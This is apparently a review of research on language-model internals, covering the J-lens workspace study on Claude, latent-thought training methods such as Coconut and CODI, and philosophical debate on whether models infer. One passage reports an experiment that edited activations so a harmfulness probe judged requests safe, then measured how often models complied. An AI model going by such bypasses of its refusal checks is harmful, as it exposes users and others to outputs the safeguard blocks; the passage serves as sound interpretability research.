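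The full test covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four kinds of question for each. The swap gave the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. A single vector can therefore work for several questions, but often it doesn't. The swap worked best for countries and worst for number words.

Swaps tended to fail when the original concept was only weakly present in the J-space. The model may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them with vectors that differ from those for the number words. Llama uses several circles to represent a total, which would fit either explanation.

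The network's wiring also supports wide use of J-space patterns. In the middle layers, feed-forward networks amplified J-lens vectors about ten times as much as random directions. In some parts of the network, J-space patterns have about a hundred times as many components reading from or writing to them as ordinary patterns do, according to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026).

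### Fluent Spanish after a swap to French

Much of what people do with language requires no deliberate thought. They can speak grammatically without being able to state the rules. Gurnee and colleagues looked for a similar division in Claude by giving it several tasks that all depended on recognizing the language of a Spanish passage. In each one, they swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space:

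| Task | Without the swap | With the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in the language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway through | Yes | Yes |

The pattern was similar across eight passages. "Spanish" was in the J-space during every task, but the model relied on it only when naming the language or inferring something from it. The model must also have the information in another form, which it uses to write Spanish.

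Sometimes information enters the J-space only when the model is asked for it. Claude tracks the number of characters in a line to decide where to break it. No number words appeared in the J-space while it did this, and swapping them had no effect on the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the line's length, number words appeared, and replacing the forties with the sixties changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked only for the first letter of the number, the same swap changed the answer from F to S.

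Gurnee and colleagues suggest that what is automatic for a language model could be defined as what does not depend on the J-space. It would then be trivially true that automatic tasks do not need the J-space. The comparisons above are more informative because the model needs the same information in each case but uses it differently.

### Removing the J-space

In a broader test, the researchers removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at each position across a range of middle layers. They kept the vectors for the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the removal would affect its hidden steps more than its choice of the next word. In the strongest version of this test, accuracy on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Predictions of ordinary text changed much less.

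They then tried fourteen tasks. Sonnet 4.5 still did about as well as before at answering multiple-choice questions, finding the odd one out, extracting answers from a passage, and judging sentiment and grammar. It did worse than an intact Haiku 4.5 at analogies, summaries, trivia, two-step questions, translation, sonnets and decoding a simple cipher.

The other two tasks used the same school arithmetic problems. Removing the J-space hurt performance much more when the model had to answer immediately than when it could write out its working. Gurnee and colleagues think that writing partly replaces the J-space. Once the model has written "21", later steps can read the number from the text, so the model does not have to hold it internally. People use paper for much the same reason when they multiply large numbers.

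The results fit the loss of hidden steps better than a general difficulty with producing words. Most of the tasks that suffered do require free writing, and the researchers spared only the likeliest next words, whereas a summary or sonnet needs many others later. But two-step questions, which have very short answers, suffered severely, while written arithmetic held up well even though it requires a lot of writing.

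The boundary between automatic and flexible tasks is still unclear. Performance on both trivia and translation declined, although recalling a single fact or translating fluently can seem automatic. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot predict whether a new task will be automatic or flexible.

### Tests on open models

Other researchers can repeat these experiments on models whose weights anyone can download. In the *Jacobian Lens* on the website Neuronpedia, a Qwen model answers the spider question without writing any intermediate steps, and "spiders" is at the top of its J-space.

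Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia reproduced some of the results on Qwen 3.6 27B. Swaps had a weak effect on the model's reports, and the multilingual tests worked. They could not reproduce the rhyme and arithmetic results, perhaps because of mistakes in the experiments or because the model is less capable.

On two-step questions, swapping the answer consistently worked better than swapping the hidden step. Nanda suspects the questions were too easy and used pairs such as France and Paris. The vectors for "France" and "Paris" might differ by a fixed country-to-capital offset, much as "king" and "queen" differ by gender. Changing "France" to "China" would then also push "Paris" towards "Beijing", without the model taking two steps. The timing of the swaps is evidence against this explanation for Claude, but it remains a serious possibility for Qwen.

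The team also found that phrases such as "what does it mean" appeared in the J-space when a sentence was ambiguous. This was visible because Qwen's vocabulary includes whole Chinese phrases as single tokens. Given "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", the model normally explained the pun. In an example chosen to illustrate the effect, the team steered it away from these phrases, and it praised the egg as a nutritious breakfast. The result is preliminary, but it suggests that the J-space can contain something like a question as well as possible answers.

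*JLence*, an independent reproduction on four Qwen and Gemma models with up to 9 billion parameters, confirms that one swap from "France" to "China" can change the answers to several questions. The division between flexible and automatic tasks did not reappear. After a swap from "Spanish" to "French", the models both named French as the language and continued the passage in French. In the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, removing a version of the J-space reduced multi-step reasoning by 35.6%, while removing the same number of random directions reduced it by 31.8%. These models are much smaller than Claude, and the removal method was different, so the division may depend on model size or on the method.

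*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* tested two small versions of GPT-2 and found that the older logit lens almost always predicted the next token better than the J-lens did. Gurnee and colleagues also found the J-lens worst at this task, so the result is only weak evidence against it. Its poor performance on the five tokens after that is stronger evidence, because the lens is supposed to detect what a model may say later. Neither measurement tests whether the J-lens finds hidden steps on the way to an answer.

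### What a list of words leaves out

The J-lens can identify only concepts that have their own token. "Prompt injection", a term for hidden instructions that try to manipulate a model, appears as "prompt" and "injection", and a person has to put the two together. Some concepts may not correspond to any short list of words. At some positions, Gurnee and colleagues could not make sense of the J-lens's top-ranked words.

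A list also doesn't show how its words relate to each other. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could come from a thought about how many legs a spider has, or from one about eight spiders that have legs. Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long suggest in their commentary that the model's real workspace could have separate vectors for a dog that acts and a dog that is acted on. The J-lens would miss this distinction. Evidence that models bind words to roles has to come from other methods, such as the edits that moved "clever" from the doctor to the lawyer.

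*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) argues that the lens favors directions that affect the output strongly and consistently across many positions and contexts. Measurements on several open models agree with this. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) finds that the effects the lens averages are concentrated among nearby positions and at a few particular positions elsewhere in the text. The J-space may therefore leave out ideas that matter only briefly or in unusual contexts, even if the model reasons with them.

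Natural language autoencoders describe activations in sentences, so they are not limited to single words. One part turns an activation into text, and another tries to rebuild the activation from that text, so training favors descriptions that preserve information. According to Gurnee and colleagues, the descriptions can include phrases and relations that the J-lens cannot express, but they take much more computation to produce and may contain details that are not in the activation. Nanda is also not fully confident in them. Even an accurate description would not show that the activation itself is structured like a sentence, because the part that writes the text could supply the grammar.

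### Reporting an injected concept

People can often say what they are thinking about, and researchers test whether models can do the same by adding a concept to their activations. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude that someone might have implanted a thought in it, and wrote the start of its reply, which said that it had detected one. Without an injection, the most likely next word was "elephant". When they added the J-lens vector for "lightning" while Claude read the question, it named lightning, and it named the injected concept in most trials. It did not say the word earlier in its reply, which counts against the explanation that the vector simply made it more likely to say "lightning" at any point. But because the researchers wrote the claim of detection themselves, the experiment tests whether Claude can name an injected concept, not whether it can detect one. Derek Shiller, one of the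 commentators, concluded in December 2026 that the evidence on whether models can report injected concepts is messy.

A model may report a concept correctly without explaining how it used that concept. Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who wrote another of the commentaries, cite earlier Anthropic work in which a model's account of how it added two numbers had little to do with the method it used. People also invent explanations of their own behavior, so this failure alone does not distinguish models from human thinkers.

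### Comparison with the brain's workspace

Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space with the global workspace proposed by the cognitive scientist Bernard Baars. In his theory, many specialized brain processes work in parallel and largely separately. A shared workspace holds a small amount of information and makes it available to all of them, so a person can report it and reason with it. The theory is one account of conscious thought, but Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has any experience.

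Butlin and colleagues distinguish three claims the comparison could involve. The weakest is that a model has a set of representations it can report and use flexibly, and they consider the evidence for this strong. A stronger claim is that these representations form one unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters it and how it affects the rest of the network. The strongest is that this stream connects specialized modules, as in the original theory.

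Butlin and colleagues see signs of a unified stream but are not convinced. The J-lens vectors might have little in common beyond a connection to words, with some useful for arithmetic and others for creative writing. Their unusually wide effects could partly result from the lens selecting directions that influence later output. Some attention heads seem to specialize in carrying J-space content from one position to another, and removing the top 1% of them cut reports of injected concepts from 54% to 9%. But they note that the scores used to identify these heads are averages, so each head might carry only a fragment of the J-space. Nobody has yet explained how information gets into the J-space.

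Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory for the brain, see many similarities, including limited capacity. About 25 J-lens vectors can be active at once, but several may describe the same idea. When Claude read lists of unrelated words, only about six of them were in the J-space at any point, and only one or two in a single layer. When the words were all animals, nearly all the animals on the list soon appeared, including ones Claude had not read yet. The model was apparently tracking the category rather than the individual words.

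Another similarity is what neuroscientists call ignition. When a faint image becomes strong enough to notice, brain activity jumps instead of growing in proportion to the image's strength. Gurnee and colleagues imitated a faint image by mixing the embeddings of two countries in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit". In the early layers, the activation followed the proportions of the mixture. From about 38% of the way through the network, it switched sharply from one country to the other as the proportions changed. The J-space also begins to have meaningful content at this depth, although the measurement of the switch did not use the J-lens.

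Dehaene and Naccache also suggest a link to the language of thought. At any one time, a few J-lens vectors stand out strongly from the rest, as they would expect if a continuous system imitated separate symbols. This pattern is suggestive, but a language of thought also needs rules for combining its symbols, and a few strong words could just as well be an unordered list.

They also see important differences. The brain's workspace probably depends on specialized neurons with long connections, while the J-space uses the same numbers as everything else in the activation. Loops between brain areas can keep a thought active and develop it for as long as necessary, but a transformer has a fixed number of layers for each token. To continue a longer chain of reasoning, it has to output a word and take it back as input, unless it is designed to feed back a vector instead.

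## Models trained to reason in vectors instead of words

A language model that writes out its reasoning picks a token at every step and starts the next step from that token's fixed embedding. Later steps can still use activations from earlier layers through attention, but they cannot use the final activation vector, which may have favored several tokens. Since 2024, researchers have trained models to take this vector as their next input instead of picking a token. They call these vectors continuous or latent thoughts. The name is justified only if the vectors serve the same function as written reasoning steps, which several groups have tested by changing or removing the vectors.

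### Feeding the final vector back

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, called their method Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", and applied it to GPT-2. After reading a question, the model enters a latent mode in which it no longer scores the vocabulary, picks a token or looks up an embedding. The only change is in what it receives next:

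- Written reasoning: next input = embedding of the chosen token
- Coconut: next input = h, the final activation

Each round is another pass through all the layers. After a fixed number of rounds, six in the main experiments, the model returns to ordinary text and writes its answer.

Hao and colleagues argue that such a vector can hold several possible next steps at once. Suppose vectors have three numbers, and the output vectors are (1, 0, 0) for "lempus", (0, 1, 0) for "grimpus" and (0, 0, 1) for "carpet". (The first two are made-up categories from a reasoning test.) If h is (2, 1.8, 0), softmax gives them probabilities of 51%, 42% and 7%. A model that writes its reasoning would probably pick "lempus", and its next input would be the same as if the probability of "lempus" had been 100%. Coconut's next input is (2, 1.8, 0) itself, in which the number for "grimpus" is nearly as large as the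 number for "lempus".

### Taking the written steps away

GPT-2 has to learn to use such inputs, and Coconut teaches it by removing written steps in stages. In one training problem, a company has 600 employees, of whom 30% got a promotion and 10% a bonus, and the question is how many got neither. The written solution is:

1. 600 × 30 / 100 = 180
2. 600 × 10 / 100 = 60
3. 600 − 240 = 360

With two latent thoughts for each missing step, training proceeds as follows:

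| Stage | What follows the question |
|---|---|
| 0 | Steps 1, 2 and 3, then the answer |
| 1 | Two thoughts, steps 2 and 3, then the answer |
| 2 | Four thoughts, step 3, then the answer |
| 3 | Six thoughts, then the answer |

*Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) writes the quantity that training minimizes at stage k as

loss(k) = average of −log P(steps k+1 to M | h(k), question)

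Here M is the number of written steps and h(k) is the latent state that replaces the first k. The loss is small when the model gives the remaining steps a high probability. The replaced steps do not appear in the formula, so the thoughts that replace step 1 need not encode 180. Hao and colleagues see this as an advantage, because the model may find a better way to represent a step than human language. But a thought can also encode nothing useful if the model can work out the rest from the question.

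Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, suspected that models forget earlier stages, and replaced the stages with two tasks that one model learns together. As the teacher, the model reads the question and the written steps. As the student, it produces six latent thoughts. Both then give the answer after the words "The answer is:", and training minimizes

loss = α × teacher loss + β × student loss + γ × distance

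The distance measures how much the student's activations at the colon differ from the teacher's, layer by layer. For example, if the teacher's activation is (1, 3) and the student's is (0, 5), the distance is 1 + 2 = 3. Training adjusts only the student to reduce this distance. Shen and colleagues chose the colon because the model is about to answer there, so its activation should reflect the reasoning so far. They left out the last written step because the teacher could copy the answer from it. Including that step cut accuracy from 43.7% to 31.7%.

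CODI therefore trains the model to reach a target internal state after its thoughts, while Coconut trains it to predict the text that follows them. Neither method specifies what a particular thought should encode.

### Early results and the pause-token control

Hao and colleagues compared Coconut with written reasoning on GSM8k, a set of school math problems, and on ProsQA. Each ProsQA problem lists statements such as "Every grimpus is a rorpus", and the model has to find a chain of them that links a character such as Alex to the right category.

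| GPT-2 trained with | GSM8k | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Answers only | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Coconut's stages, but with pause tokens | 24.1% | 96.6% |

CODI did better than Coconut at math. With GPT-2 it scored 43.7%, against 44.1% for written reasoning, and with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model it scored 55.6%, against 61.6%. These models are very small by 2026 standards, so the results are useful mainly as evidence about latent thoughts.

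To explain Coconut's success on ProsQA, Hao and colleagues made it switch to words after one or two thoughts and recorded the probability of each category it might name. In one problem about Alex, "lempus" had the highest probability after one thought, at 0.33. After two thoughts, "rorpus" had the highest, at 0.87, although it follows from "grimpus", not "lempus". The model had apparently kept both branches open, as a breadth-first search does when it examines every first step before going deeper. Delaying the choice helps because categories near the end of a chain are easier to judge.

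This could also explain why written reasoning did better at math. According to *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought*, picking a token commits a model to one path, which makes early mistakes more harmful but allows precise computation. Subtraction, for example, is hard to do with a vector that mixes 180 with 190.

The last row of the table is a problem for the search explanation. The model in that row received the same learned pause tokens in every problem, and no vector passed from one round to the next. It still scored 96.6% on ProsQA, so almost all of the gain there must come from something other than the feedback, most likely the staged training. On GSM8k, the model scored 10 points higher with feedback than with pause tokens.

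In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) then tested whether the search pattern depends on feedback. In the model with pause tokens, probability also gathered on the right categories as the rounds went by. A version of Coconut that kept the feedback but mixed up the training stages showed the reverse.

Aswal and colleagues found a similar problem with the evidence for CODI. Shen and colleagues had applied the logit lens to CODI's thoughts and looked for the intermediate results of the written solution. Among problems that the model solved, the results matched in 97.1% of those with one intermediate step, 83.9% with two and 75.0% with three, which made the thoughts look like a scratchpad. In the tests by Aswal and colleagues, however, intermediate results turned up more often at the pause tokens than in CODI's thoughts, and the match with the order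 of the written steps weakened quickly in every model. Finding intermediate results in the activations therefore does not show that they were produced by the latent thoughts or that the model depends on them.

### Swapping one question's thoughts for another's

A written step from the wrong problem usually ruins a solution. In December 2025, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, tested whether a latent thought from the wrong problem does the same. They trained four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on category puzzles, once with written reasoning and once with Coconut, and then gave them MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Before each model answered, they exchanged its reasoning on one question for its reasoning on another:

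| Model | Written reasoning, before and after | Latent thoughts, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.8%, 43.4% | 60.9%, 61.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 75.2%, 25.3% | 39.7%, 40.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2%, 37.3% | 71.3%, 69.9% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5%, 23.7% | 74.4%, 71.0% |

Exchanging written reasoning changed more than half of the answers in every model. Exchanging latent thoughts changed between 8% and 23%.

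In another experiment, the researchers trained a probe to recognize harmful requests and made the smallest change to the activations that led the probe to classify a request as safe. If the model relied on those activations, it should then comply. For the two Llama models, this worked in at least half the cases when the researchers changed the written reasoning, but in at most 5% when they changed the latent thoughts. For Qwen, the two rates were close, at 11.9% and 9.6%.

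Zhang and colleagues conclude that latent thoughts are placeholders and that Coconut succeeds through shortcuts. To test for shortcuts, they altered the training questions so that option C was correct about 75% of the time. On a balanced test, about 70% of the model's wrong answers were C, compared with about 30% after ordinary training. They also trained the model on another set of questions, each accompanied by a passage related to the correct answer. The model then scored almost 100% when a test question came with such a passage, 13% when it didn't, and almost zero when the passage concerned a wrong answer.

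The swap is good evidence that the latent thoughts had little effect on the models' MMLU answers. But the models had learned to produce latent thoughts for category puzzles, and general-knowledge questions may not need intermediate steps. Written reasoning from another question can also state a wrong answer, which could mislead a model more than an uninformative vector would.

The shortcut experiments show that a Coconut model can learn a shortcut, as most networks would from such data, but they don't establish that latent thoughts are the cause. Errors due to the misleading passages rose from 20% after the first round of training, when the model still reasoned in words, to almost 100% from the second round on. By then, however, the model had also had more training on the altered questions. Zhang and colleagues call their explanation of why Coconut takes shortcuts largely speculative.

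### Arithmetic gives a different result

In February 2026, Li, Bai and colleagues reported in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* that latent thoughts affect answers. They tested Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2, a 1-billion-parameter Llama and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen by replacing one of the six thoughts with zeros. On GSM8k, this changed between 10% and 20% of the answers in several settings, and sometimes more. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, it mostly changed fewer than 10%. The effect depended on which thought they replaced and was smaller in the stronger models.

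They also measured how changing one step affected the answer they could read out at each later step. In written reasoning, a change mostly affected the very next step. In latent reasoning, its influence often skipped steps, with early thoughts directly affecting the last one. Latent thoughts are therefore not simply written steps in another format. But skipping is not necessarily a fault, since in the problem about employees, the 180 from step 1 is needed only in step 3.

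Li and colleagues also looked for competing options, using yes-or-no questions that a model answered differently on different runs. They scored each step by the smaller of the two answers' probabilities, so 90% yes and 10% no gives 0.1, while an even split gives 0.5. When they scored the two answers directly, the score was low from the first thought onward. A probe on the same vectors gave much higher scores until the last thought, where they dropped. The vectors may thus retain information about the other answer after the model already favors one answer. This is some support for the idea that one vector can hold several options, but the probe cannot show that the model weighs them.

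Aswal and colleagues removed all the thoughts at once from versions of GPT-2:

| Version | ProsQA, with and without thoughts | GSM8k, with and without thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0%, 97.8% | 35.7%, 7.7% |
| CODI | 80.0%, 80.0% | 41.8%, 25.6% |
| Pause tokens | 95.4%, 95.6% | 26.4%, 21.4% |
| Coconut, stages mixed | 96.0%, 91.8% | 30.8%, 39.1% |

On the category puzzles, where Hao and colleagues had seen a search, most of the models did just as well without any thoughts. On arithmetic, Coconut's accuracy fell by more than half, to 7.7%. Part of that loss probably occurred because answering without thoughts was unfamiliar to the model, since Hao and colleagues got 16.5% from a model trained only on answers. The version with mixed stages improved without thoughts, perhaps because its training still included stages with written steps, which it could fall back on.

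A further experiment avoids this difficulty because it leaves every thought in place. Aswal and colleagues ran a model on two problems with different answers and copied the activations at the thoughts from the first run into the second. On the category puzzles, this did not help restore the first problem's answer. On arithmetic in both Coconut and CODI, copying all the thoughts together restored that answer better than copying activations from the question. Thoughts from one problem can therefore override the text of another, which a placeholder could not do. Aswal and colleagues conclude that the influence of latent thoughts is a matter of degree and varies with the task.

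### Legal moves in chess

*The Weight of Silence* (Kshirsagar, July 2026) tested a larger model on a task outside math and logic. Kshirsagar taught Qwen3-14B to explain chess moves, replaced sections of the explanations in stages with latent thoughts, and then used reinforcement learning to reward legal and good moves. The share of legal moves rose from 48% to 61%, and false claims of checkmate fell from 19 in 100 positions to none. The quality of the moves did not improve.

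Kshirsagar then interfered with the thoughts, both before and after reinforcement learning. Replacing every thought with the same fixed vector, or with random noise of similar size, made no measurable difference. Removing the thoughts lowered accuracy slightly, though for the final model the drop was statistically clear only in a sample ten times larger. Replacing them with exact zeros left only 1% of moves legal before reinforcement learning and 9% after it. Kshirsagar concludes that training with latent thoughts improved the model's weights, but that the model does not use the thoughts when it plays.

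Replacing the thoughts with zeros ruined the model's play even though the content of the thoughts made no difference, presumably because the model had never met such an input. Li and colleagues also replaced thoughts with zeros, so the changes they found in the model's answers could be partly due to the unfamiliar input. In examples from one model, averages and noise produced a similar pattern across the six thoughts, but the weaker changes usually had smaller effects. The copying experiment avoids this problem because it uses thoughts that the model produced itself.

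The four studies' measurements are easier to reconcile than their conclusions. Latent thoughts mattered for arithmetic in small models, but mattered little for general knowledge, category puzzles and legal chess moves. This may be because only the arithmetic required intermediate results. Or large models may be able to do the work in a single pass and have less use for extra rounds, which would fit the weaker effects that Li and colleagues saw in stronger models. Swapping the thoughts between arithmetic problems in a large model would help to separate these explanations. Until then, the evidence doesn't justify calling latent thoughts in general either "placeholders" or a "scratchpad".

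### When a latent thought is valid

Seddik and Fard (2026), in *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?*, propose a standard that does not depend on accuracy. Let x be a question, u the reasoning so far, v whatever the model writes next, and T the latent thought that replaces u. A set of latent thoughts is valid if

P(v | x, u) = P(v | x, T)

and if two contexts share a thought exactly when they lead to the same probabilities for the model's output. (Once the output is complete, only its meaning counts.) Seddik and Fard prove that, for a finite set of questions, this is equivalent to four properties in their strongest form. Their example is the question "Is 13 prime, and why?", to which the model replies that it is, because no integer from 2 to 12 divides it.

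*Causality* requires that the thought can stand in for the written reasoning. After either one, the model should be equally likely to continue "Therefore, 13 is prime." The measure compares the error D, the gap between the two sets of probabilities, with the gap when the model gets no reasoning at all:

R = 1 − D(with the thought) / D(with nothing)

If the gap is 2.0 with nothing and 0.5 with the thought, R is 0.75. A thought passes only if its score is closer to 1, the written reasoning's score, than to a random vector's score.

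*Minimality* requires the thought to drop whatever the answer does not need, such as an irrelevant sentence in the question about who wrote *Hamlet*. One score measures how much the thought helps the model produce the answer. Another measures how much it helps the model restate the question, beyond what the answer already reveals. Each score is 0 when the model is given no thought and 1 when it is given the corresponding text (the answer or the question), so an ideal thought scores 1 for the answer and 0 for the question.

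*Separability* requires different thoughts for "Is 13 prime, and why?" and "Is 14 prime, and why?", which differ by one token but have different answers. To test this, the researchers fit a linear map from thoughts to vectors for the model's answers. They then check, on new questions, whether each mapped thought is closer to the vectors for its own answers than to those for another question's answers. The thoughts must do better on this test than vectors for the questions alone.

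*Stability* requires the thought to stay the same if the model words its answer differently, for instance "13 has no divisors other than 1 and itself". It also requires the thought to preserve uncertainty, so if the model answers yes on some runs and no on others, the thought should reflect both. Seddik and Fard test whether thoughts preserve uncertainty by sampling eight answers to each question and checking whether a direction in the thoughts separates questions with one kind of answer from those with several. They don't yet have a measure of whether thoughts stay the same when the wording changes.

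They applied the measures to three methods that add latent thoughts without training, including one that feeds back the final activation as Coconut does. All three failed on every property. Among trained methods, which they tested on GSM8k, CODI passed on everything except minimality, as did SIM-CoT, which also trains each thought on the matching written step. A third, CoLaR, failed on both minimality and causality. The failures on minimality arose because the model could recover little of the answer from the thoughts when asked for it directly, not because the thoughts kept too much of the question.

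CODI's result agrees with the finding that its thoughts affect arithmetic. But validity tests whether a thought can replace text, which is a weaker standard than thinking. To prove that the four properties are compatible, Seddik and Fard construct a model whose thoughts are lists of probabilities for the possible answers. For the question about 13, the thought could be (0.9, 0.1), meaning a 0.9 probability of yes and 0.1 of no. A model that had memorized the answer could have that thought without reasoning. The definition also requires two questions to share a thought if the model gives the same bare "yes" to both with the same probability. A question about prime numbers and one about Paris could therefore share a thought, although a person who answers yes to both has two different beliefs.

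### Reasoning in words that changes the vectors

Ordinary reasoning models write out their steps, often at great length, and their activations can change in a more thought-like way as they write. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) studied QwQ-32B on puzzles about stacking blocks. The "mystery" version keeps the same rules but replaces the usual words with unrelated ones, so "attack" might mean "pick up" and "craves" might mean "is on top of". QwQ solved 96% of the ordinary puzzles and about a third of the mystery ones, typically after writing 15,000 to 20,000 tokens. A model of the same size without training in long reasoning solved 38% of the ordinary puzzles and none of the mystery ones.

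The researchers made up more sets of names for the same actions and recorded the activations at those names as the model reasoned. From each action's vector they subtracted the average for all the actions, leaving what distinguished that action from the others. Early on, the vectors for "pick up" under different names had little in common. They grew more alike over about 7,000 tokens, roughly until the model stopped examining single actions and began to build plans. Vectors for different actions moved apart. The activation at "attack" had come to encode what the action does in the puzzle rather than what the word usually means.

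Kharlapenko and colleagues tested whether this helps the model by taking vectors from late in successful attempts and inserting them early in new ones. Accuracy rose from 33% to as much as 43%, and vectors averaged over several sets of names worked best. Averaging keeps what the vectors have in common across names, so this is evidence that the model uses a representation partly independent of the words. The representation is only partly independent, since accuracy ranged from 5% to 47% depending on the names. Pairs whose ordinary meanings are related, such as "plant" and "harvest", were among the hardest.

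The change does not require a reasoning model. When the model from which QwQ was developed was given QwQ's text, its activations adapted in much the same way, only slightly more slowly. QwQ differs in that it usually writes enough text for the adaptation to happen. The written steps give the vectors a new meaning, and the vectors then guide further steps. Coconut and CODI remove the written steps from this process.

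### From a label to evidence

Hao and colleagues call the vector h a thought because it takes the place of a written step in the loop. A pause token can take the same place, and so can a fixed vector in the chess model, without any loss of accuracy. Position in the loop therefore cannot be what makes something a thought, and neither can readable content, since intermediate results also appear at pause tokens.

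Better evidence would come from changing one part of the reasoning and predicting the effect. In the problem about employees, a researcher could look for the part of a latent thought that encodes 180 promotions and change it to 120. If the later steps use that number, the answer should go from 360 to 420. This test would be more convincing than copying all the thoughts from another problem, because those may already contain that problem's answer. The evidence would be stronger still if the same edit changed the reply to "How many employees got a promotion?", and if a model with pause tokens did not respond the same way.

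Replacing "spider" with "ant" in Claude's activations was a successful experiment of this kind. Claude normally reasons in words, and nobody had trained those activations to serve as thoughts.

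## Whether the steps between these vectors count as thinking

Swapping "spider" for "ant" showed that the representation of the animal helped Claude arrive at the number of legs. Claude may have used "spider" as a premise to infer "eight", or it may only have associated the two, as people associate "salt" with "pepper". Philosophers disagree about whether language models ever draw conclusions, and about whether a mind that only made associations would be thinking.

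### The argument from rationality

In 2024, Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang argued that language models do not think. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, set out their argument like this:

1. If language models think, they are rational.
2. If language models think, they are not rational.
3. So language models do not think.

The argument is valid because its premises imply that a thinking model would be both rational and not rational. Stoljar and Zhang call a thinker rational if most of its inferences are correct. An inference is correct if the beliefs it starts from entail or support the belief it ends with.

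Models would fail this standard, they argue, because their starting beliefs would always be about words. "Paris" often follows "the capital of France is" in English text, but that fact alone does not support a conclusion about a city. A model could correctly infer other facts about words from it, but would then be thinking only about words. A state that led to correct results in situations no training text described would be evidence against this view. Othello-GPT's legal moves on impossible boards are a small example.

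Stoljar and Zhang argue that thinkers must be rational. They imagine an individual whose beliefs never support one another, and they would rather say that this individual does not think than that it thinks extremely badly. Gottlieb and colleagues reply that being irrational means making incorrect inferences, which are still inferences and therefore thinking. For example, a math teacher who finds a bad step in a student's work does not conclude that the student made no inference.

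The reply succeeds against the premise as stated, since a thinker could be wrong most of the time. It is less convincing when none of the thinker's steps make sense. The teacher recognizes a bad step as an inference partly because the student's other steps make sense. Without those, explaining why the steps were inferences and not noise would be hard and would require a theory of inference.

### Three theories of inference

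The philosopher Paul Boghossian holds that someone who infers from the rain that the ground is wet must *take* the rain to support that conclusion. People can be wrong about what supports what, so bad inferences are possible. It is unclear what taking would be in a neural network, particularly as Boghossian denies that it requires a thought about one's own thoughts. One sign of it would be a state that could be removed to stop the model from drawing the conclusion without affecting its grasp of the premises.

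Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum ask for less. On their theory, a step is an inference if it meets three conditions:

- Both states have a sentence-like structure.
- The system has a built-in rule that applies to the states because of that structure.
- Nothing else intervenes to cause the step.

For example, a rule might lead from "x is F" and "if x is F, then x is G" to "x is G", whether x is a chair or a couch. A rule can be bad. A system can also have a good rule but rarely follow it, because having a rule depends on what the system would do if nothing went wrong.

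Gottlieb and colleagues cite evidence that transformers do not bind variables and have only limited systematicity. The work on words in roles and on attention heads that handle variables has since weakened that evidence. But they also point out that for a step between sentence-like states to count as thinking, the structure of the states has to cause it, because mere association could also link them. Yang and colleagues' experiment with "lamp fish lamp" comes close to showing that structure causes the step, because copying the output of certain heads changed the answer to fit a different pattern of the same random words.

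Cameron Buckner's theory treats inference as a refined form of association that requires neither rules nor sentences. Lions do not usually hunt giraffes, whose kicks are dangerous, but some lions in the Selous Game Reserve have learned that a giraffe stuck in a sandy riverbed is safe prey. A lioness who sees a giraffe there judges that the scene resembles earlier ones and attacks. If a storm has left the sand slightly too shallow to trap the giraffe, she gets kicked, but her judgment still counts as an inference under Buckner's theory.

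Buckner considers this more than simple association because it is flexible. The same sight means danger in one place and food in another. Language models plausibly do something similar. In the puzzles about stacking blocks, the activation at "attack" came to encode "pick up" because of how the puzzle used the word. If Buckner is right, models that only associate could still make inferences.

### A test based on what can change a step

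Gottlieb and colleagues propose a test instead of choosing among these theories, and illustrate it with lutefisk, a Scandinavian fish dish. Someone who vomits after eating lutefisk will feel sick at the smell, and learning that the real cause was poison on the fish will not do much to stop the nausea. Repeatedly presenting the smell without the sickness (*extinction*) can weaken the association, and so can pairing the smell with something of the opposite value (*counterconditioning*). By contrast, someone who believes, because of a sign on the door, that a shop closes at six will reconsider that belief on learning that the sign is old.

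Their argument is:

1. If extinction or counterconditioning can directly change a mental step and reasons cannot, the step is probably associative.
2. Only extinction and counterconditioning can directly change the mental steps of language models.
3. So if language models think, they probably think only by association.

To defend the claim about language models, they go through the ways of changing a model's behavior:

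| Method | Example | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| More training on text | A model that learned to follow "sleep" with "furiously" switches to "peacefully" after training on Wikipedia | Extinction |
| Training on people's ratings | Low scores stop a model from replying "that's a stupid question" | Counterconditioning |
| Raising the temperature, which makes the choice of tokens more random | Answers to "Where is Paris?" become more varied | Not a direct change to any particular step |
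| Prompting | The user writes "Baltimore is not in Texas" | Not a change by reasons |

Prompting is the difficult case, because a model told that x = 1, 2 and 3 go with y = 3, 5 and 7 can work out that x = 4 goes with y = 9. Gottlieb and colleagues grant that this does not look much like associative learning. But they argue that a reason can influence a thinker only if the thinker believes it. A model's beliefs, if it has any, would be in its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and a prompt does not change these.

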